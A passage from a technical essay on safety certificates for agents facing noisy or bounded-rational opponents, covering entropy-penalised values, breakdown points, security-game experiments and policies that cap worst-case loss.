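| 0.5 | 99.6% | −0.80 |
| 1 | More than 99.99% | −5.39 |
| Infinite | 100% | −10 |

At $b=0$ the value is the ordinary average, and as $b$ goes to infinity it becomes the minimum from the Isaacs recursion. Increasing $b$ penalises the opponent less for causing harm, which can lower the value but never raise it. A designer who is unsure of $b$ can therefore assume a larger one, just as a designer who is unsure of the opponent's moves can assume a larger action set.

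A positive penalised value is a much weaker guarantee than it looks, because the formula adds the opponent's penalty to the agent's value. The penalised value changes sign at $b\approx 0.46$. At $b=0.4$ it is still positive, at 1.43, even though the opponent picks failure 97% of the time.

What the designer does get is a lower limit on the average value. For every opponent $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V]\ge V_b-\tfrac1b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

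where $V_b$ is the penalised value. At $b=0.1$ the average stays positive for every opponent whose relative entropy from the reference is below 0.938. An opponent that picks failure 30% of the time has a relative entropy of only 0.78, so it is well within this limit.

### Breakdown points

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, the certificate can collapse at a finite price. Suppose the agent wants to keep an error $x$ near zero, its loss is the square of the next error, and the opponent can add any push $d$ at a cost of $g^2d^2$. (Here $g$ is a fixed number, not the margin function.) The opponent maximises

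$$(x+d)^2-g^2d^2=x^2+2xd-(g^2-1)d^2.$$

If $g>1$, the best push is $d=x/(g^2-1)$ and the result is

$$\frac{g^2}{g^2-1}\,x^2.$$

This is $1.33x^2$ for $g=2$, about $5.8x^2$ for $g=1.1$ and about $51x^2$ for $g=1.01$. If $g\le 1$ and $x$ isn't zero, the loss has no upper limit, because a bigger push always adds more to the opponent's gain than to its penalty.

In H-infinity control, engineers design against this kind of opponent by looking for a controller that keeps the total squared error below $g^2$ times the total squared disturbance, with $g$ as small as possible. This bound holds for disturbances of any size, but it doesn't guarantee that the system stays out of a failure set, because a large enough disturbance can still push it in.

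The threshold depends on what the agent can undo. If the opponent makes $n$ equal pushes of size $d$ and the agent can't respond, the error moves by $nd$ and the penalty is $ng^2d^2$, so the loss is finite only if $g^2>n$. If the agent can cancel the error before the last push, the threshold stays at 1. The earlier warehouse example depended in the same way on how fast the agent could correct its stock.

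The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent apply the same idea to decision-makers who distrust their own models. Their opponent distorts the probabilities of economic shocks, with a penalty proportional to the relative entropy of the distortion. Shifting the mean of a normal shock with variance $s^2$ by $d$ gives a relative entropy of $d^2/(2s^2)$, so a penalty weight of $1/b$ corresponds to $g^2=1/(2bs^2)$. With a squared loss, the value is finite only while $b<1/(2s^2)$, and Hansen and Sargent call such a limit the breakdown point. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) lists both quantal response and Hansen and Sargent's work on robustness among the uses of the entropy-penalised formula.

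A designer therefore can't make the opponent arbitrarily strong and still expect an answer. In a finite game the value can't fall without limit, but it can turn negative, as it does at $b\approx0.46$ in the table.

### Failure in the long run

A quantal opponent plays every available move with positive probability, because an exponential is never zero. In a finite game, the worst-case safe set is therefore exactly the set of states from which the agent is certain to avoid failure forever, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

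If the deletion method from the shop game removes a state, some run of at most $N$ opponent moves leads from that state to failure, whatever the agent does. If every move has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the opponent makes that run with a probability of at least $\varepsilon^N$. The value of $\lambda$ affects the probability of failure but can't make it zero. If there are no safe states, the agent faces this risk again every $N$ steps, so it is certain to fail eventually.

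In the shop game without an exit, the worst-case safe set is empty. A shop that starts with a balance of 5 then lasts this long:

| Platform | Average time until failure |
|---|---|
| Always charges 2 | 5 weeks |
| Prefers high fees, with $\lambda=1$ | About 8 weeks |
| Picks 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability | 45 weeks |
| Prefers low fees, with $\lambda=1$ | About 44,000 weeks, or 850 years |

Few shopkeepers would worry about the last platform. As with the warehouses, only a certificate with a deadline can tell it apart from the first. Software can take many steps in a short time, though. If the chance of failure is 0.0001 at each step, the chance over 10,000 steps is

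$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

To keep the total below 1%, the designer has to justify a chance of about one in a million per step.

Such small probabilities depend heavily on $\lambda$. Suppose a third party with two options prefers the harmless one by $\Delta$ units of utility. It picks the harmful one with probability $1/(1+e^{\lambda\Delta})$, which is 0.0001 when $\lambda\Delta$ is about 9.2. If the true $\lambda$ is a third lower, the probability is about 0.0021, more than twenty times as high. A less consistent third party is more dangerous in this case, because the harm comes from its mistakes.

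Level-$k$ models that predict a single move avoid these tiny probabilities, but only by ruling out every other move, which is the tightest possible limit on the opponent.

### How people choose

People behave more like noisy optimisers than like perfect ones. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,900 people to play 20 games each, drawn from 2,416 games in which both players have two options. The players got no feedback and changed partners after every game. The researchers trained a neural network on the 93,460 recorded choices and scored simpler models from 0%, for random guessing, to 100%, for predicting as well as the network. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model of noisy level-1 players who dislike risk scored 82%.

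Letting the amount of noise vary from game to game raised the score to 96%, with everyone at level 2. People chose more noisily in complex games, which also took them longer. A value of $\lambda$ from one setting may therefore not fit another. For example, a customer who makes mistakes in a complicated negotiation may respond very consistently to a simple price. The experiment measured only first attempts, so it can't show how people would play after a hundred rounds against the same agent.

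*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists alternatives to quantal response that are based on anchoring, framing and how people weigh gains against losses, and reports no consensus on which model fits people best.

The closest evidence on opponents comes from security games, in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker who knows how likely each one is to be guarded picks one. According to the survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), the best method until 2013 was MATCH, which uses no model of human behaviour. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker picks a target other than the one that is best for the attacker. Newer methods use quantal response with a subjective utility, a weighted sum of the attacker's reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard.

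Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Best Response* that experiments with human attackers have supported quantal response. MATCH can do better than quantal response, however, when the defender has the wrong behavioural parameters. PROTECT, a system deployed to protect American ports, uses quantal response.

A model that predicts attacks well isn't necessarily the best one for planning a defence. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) uses data from people choosing which of 8 or 24 targets to attack, with 44 games in each setting and 30 to 45 attacks per game. Training the attacker model for the defender's payoff instead of for accuracy improved the payoff in most comparisons, including by 33% in one with 8 targets. According to the paper, a target's position on the screen and learning during the experiment may have affected people's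 choices, but the model included neither.

### Attackers who stop thinking too soon

A defender who correctly predicts an attacker's limits can save a lot. *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) simulates a small power grid with six transmission lines, where the attacker tries to disconnect one line and the defender protects one. A level-0 attacker picks a line at random, a level-1 attacker picks the line carrying the most power (line 1), and a level-2 attacker works out which line would cost the most to lose and picks that one (line 3).

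At the Nash equilibrium, the defender chooses which line to protect at random, with probabilities that make the expected loss about 110,000 dollars whichever line the attacker chooses. If instead 57% of attackers are at level 0, 29% at level 1 and 14% at level 2, the defender should always protect line 1, which lowers the average loss to about 94,000 dollars. But an attacker who notices this can attack line 3 and cause a loss of 142,000 dollars.

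Sanjab and Saad report improvements of 78%, 67% and 55% as high-level attackers become more common, and conclude that the benefit shrinks. But their payoff table gives about 14%, 13% and 48% for the same three mixtures. The benefit is largest when most attackers are at level 2 because a level 2 attacker always hits line 3, so the defender knows which line to protect.

A defence planned for attackers who reason slightly less deeply than the real one can fail badly. *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira, 2025) simulates a ten-node network in which the attacker corrupts signals from three nodes and the defender monitors up to three. A level-$k$ defender prepares for attackers of all lower levels, but the real attacker responds to the defender's actual choice.

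| Defender's level | Cost the defender plans for | Disruption the attacker causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 408 |
| 2 | 27 | 390 |
| 3 | 41 | 713 |
| 10 | 182 | 665 |
| 17 | 319 | 316 |

The planned cost includes 1 for each monitor. Thinking further ahead doesn't reliably help at first, and the level-3 defender does much worse than the level-1 defender. The plan doesn't cover the real attack until level 17, when it matches the plan from a full worst-case analysis of all 120 possible attacks. The defender had considered only 17 of those attacks, so the hierarchy was a useful way to compute the worst-case answer, but stopping early gave no protection.

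Rahman and colleagues study what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker's consistency. Their defender hides decoys in a computer network, and the attacker knows the odds for each machine but not where the decoys are. Across 144 combinations of network, assumed $\lambda$ and true $\lambda$, they compared plans made for a quantal attacker with plans made for a perfectly rational one. The quantal plan did better every time, but on the main network of 16 machines it reduced a loss of about 77 points by only 0.03 to 0.49.

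The gain is weak evidence against worst-case planning, because the plan for the perfectly rational attacker was optimistic. It left the attacker indifferent between five machines and assumed that the attacker would choose the one best for the defender, whereas a worst-case plan would assume the one worst for the defender. The quantal plan also lost slightly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, to four simulated attackers who usually or always picked a single best target.

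### Why past opponents don't limit future ones

A designer can estimate $\lambda$ precisely from past opponents and still be wrong about the next one. Suppose one target is worth 1 unit more to an attacker than another, and past attackers picked it in 731 of 1,000 attacks. The estimate is $\lambda=1$, with a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 1.14. If the next attacker has $\lambda=5$, they would pick the better target 99.3% of the time. More data on past attackers wouldn't correct this error.

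Assuming a higher $\lambda$ than any opponent has shown is safe against the penalised opponent, whose only aim is to lower the agent's value, but it is not safe against every opponent. On Rahman and colleagues' network of eight machines, the defender's best possible payoff is −47.3 at $\lambda=0.1$, −51.2 at $\lambda=0.5$ and −49.9 at $\lambda=2$, and it approaches −48.9 for a perfectly rational attacker, so a moderately rational attacker does the most damage. A designer who wants to cover a range of $\lambda$ values therefore has to check the whole range, which Rahman and colleagues found had almost no downside in their game.

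Levels of reasoning measured in people may also be far too low for software. Experiments of this kind put people at about four levels at most. Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models in four games where each level of reasoning, up to level 10, has its own action. When told how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of the models chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 41% to 54% of trials, but was within one level of the target at least 91% of the time. Its mistakes came from reasoning for too few steps, not from getting a step wrong.

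The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. With fairly consistent opponents, they chose correctly in 80% to 91% of trials in the game of asking for units, but in under 3% of trials in a bargaining game. A program might therefore fail to exploit an agent's habits if it had to discover them, but its task would be easier if it could read the assumed level in the agent's published certificate.

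Even a large data set can mislead an agent about an opponent whose strategy never changes. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, gives an example from poker, where players who fold don't show their cards. An agent that counts only the hands it sees will conclude that its opponent never folds, and more hands will only make it more confident. Similarly, a purchasing agent may see only the offers that sellers decided to make.

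### Policies that cap the loss

A designer can use an uncertain model of the opponent while limiting what happens if the model is wrong. In the power grid, the defender can protect line 1 on some randomly chosen days and play the equilibrium strategy on the others. With the same mixture of attackers as before, the expected losses in dollars are:

| Share of days spent exploiting the model | Average loss if the model is right | Loss against the worst attacker |
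|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 20% | 107,000 | 117,000 |
| 50% | 102,000 | 126,000 |
| 100% | 94,000 | 142,000 |

For each dollar the defender hopes to save by relying on a model of the attacker, the worst attacker can cost it two dollars more. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on how much the defender trusts the model, but the defender knows the possible cost in advance.

Guo turns this into a general rule. Let $W(\pi)$ be the average payoff of a policy $\pi$ against its worst opponent, $v$ the worst-case payoff of a reference policy, and $\rho$ the amount the designer is willing to risk. The agent may use only policies with

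$$W(\pi)\ge v-\rho.$$

Guo proves that the agent's average payoff then never falls below $v-\rho$, however it chooses among these policies and however the opponent adapts. The proof is short because the condition already covers every opponent. A bad model can make the agent choose the wrong policy from the list, but the same minimum still applies. The agent can also experiment with policies on the list without losing this guarantee. In simulated poker, Guo's agent used permitted policies to reveal one opponent's hidden cards more often, which raised the gain it could prove from 0.485 to 0.692.

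The floor applies to an average, and an agent that risks $\rho$ in every round can lose $\rho$ per round for as long as it plays. For a safety certificate, the designer can count a whole run as one round and set the payoff to −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The floor then caps the probability of failure. If the agent starts in the worst-case safe set and $\rho=0$, the rule allows only policies that never fail against any opponent. The designer can still use a quantal or level-$k$ model to choose among the actions the safety filter permits, and an error in that model can make the agent less efficient but not unsafe.
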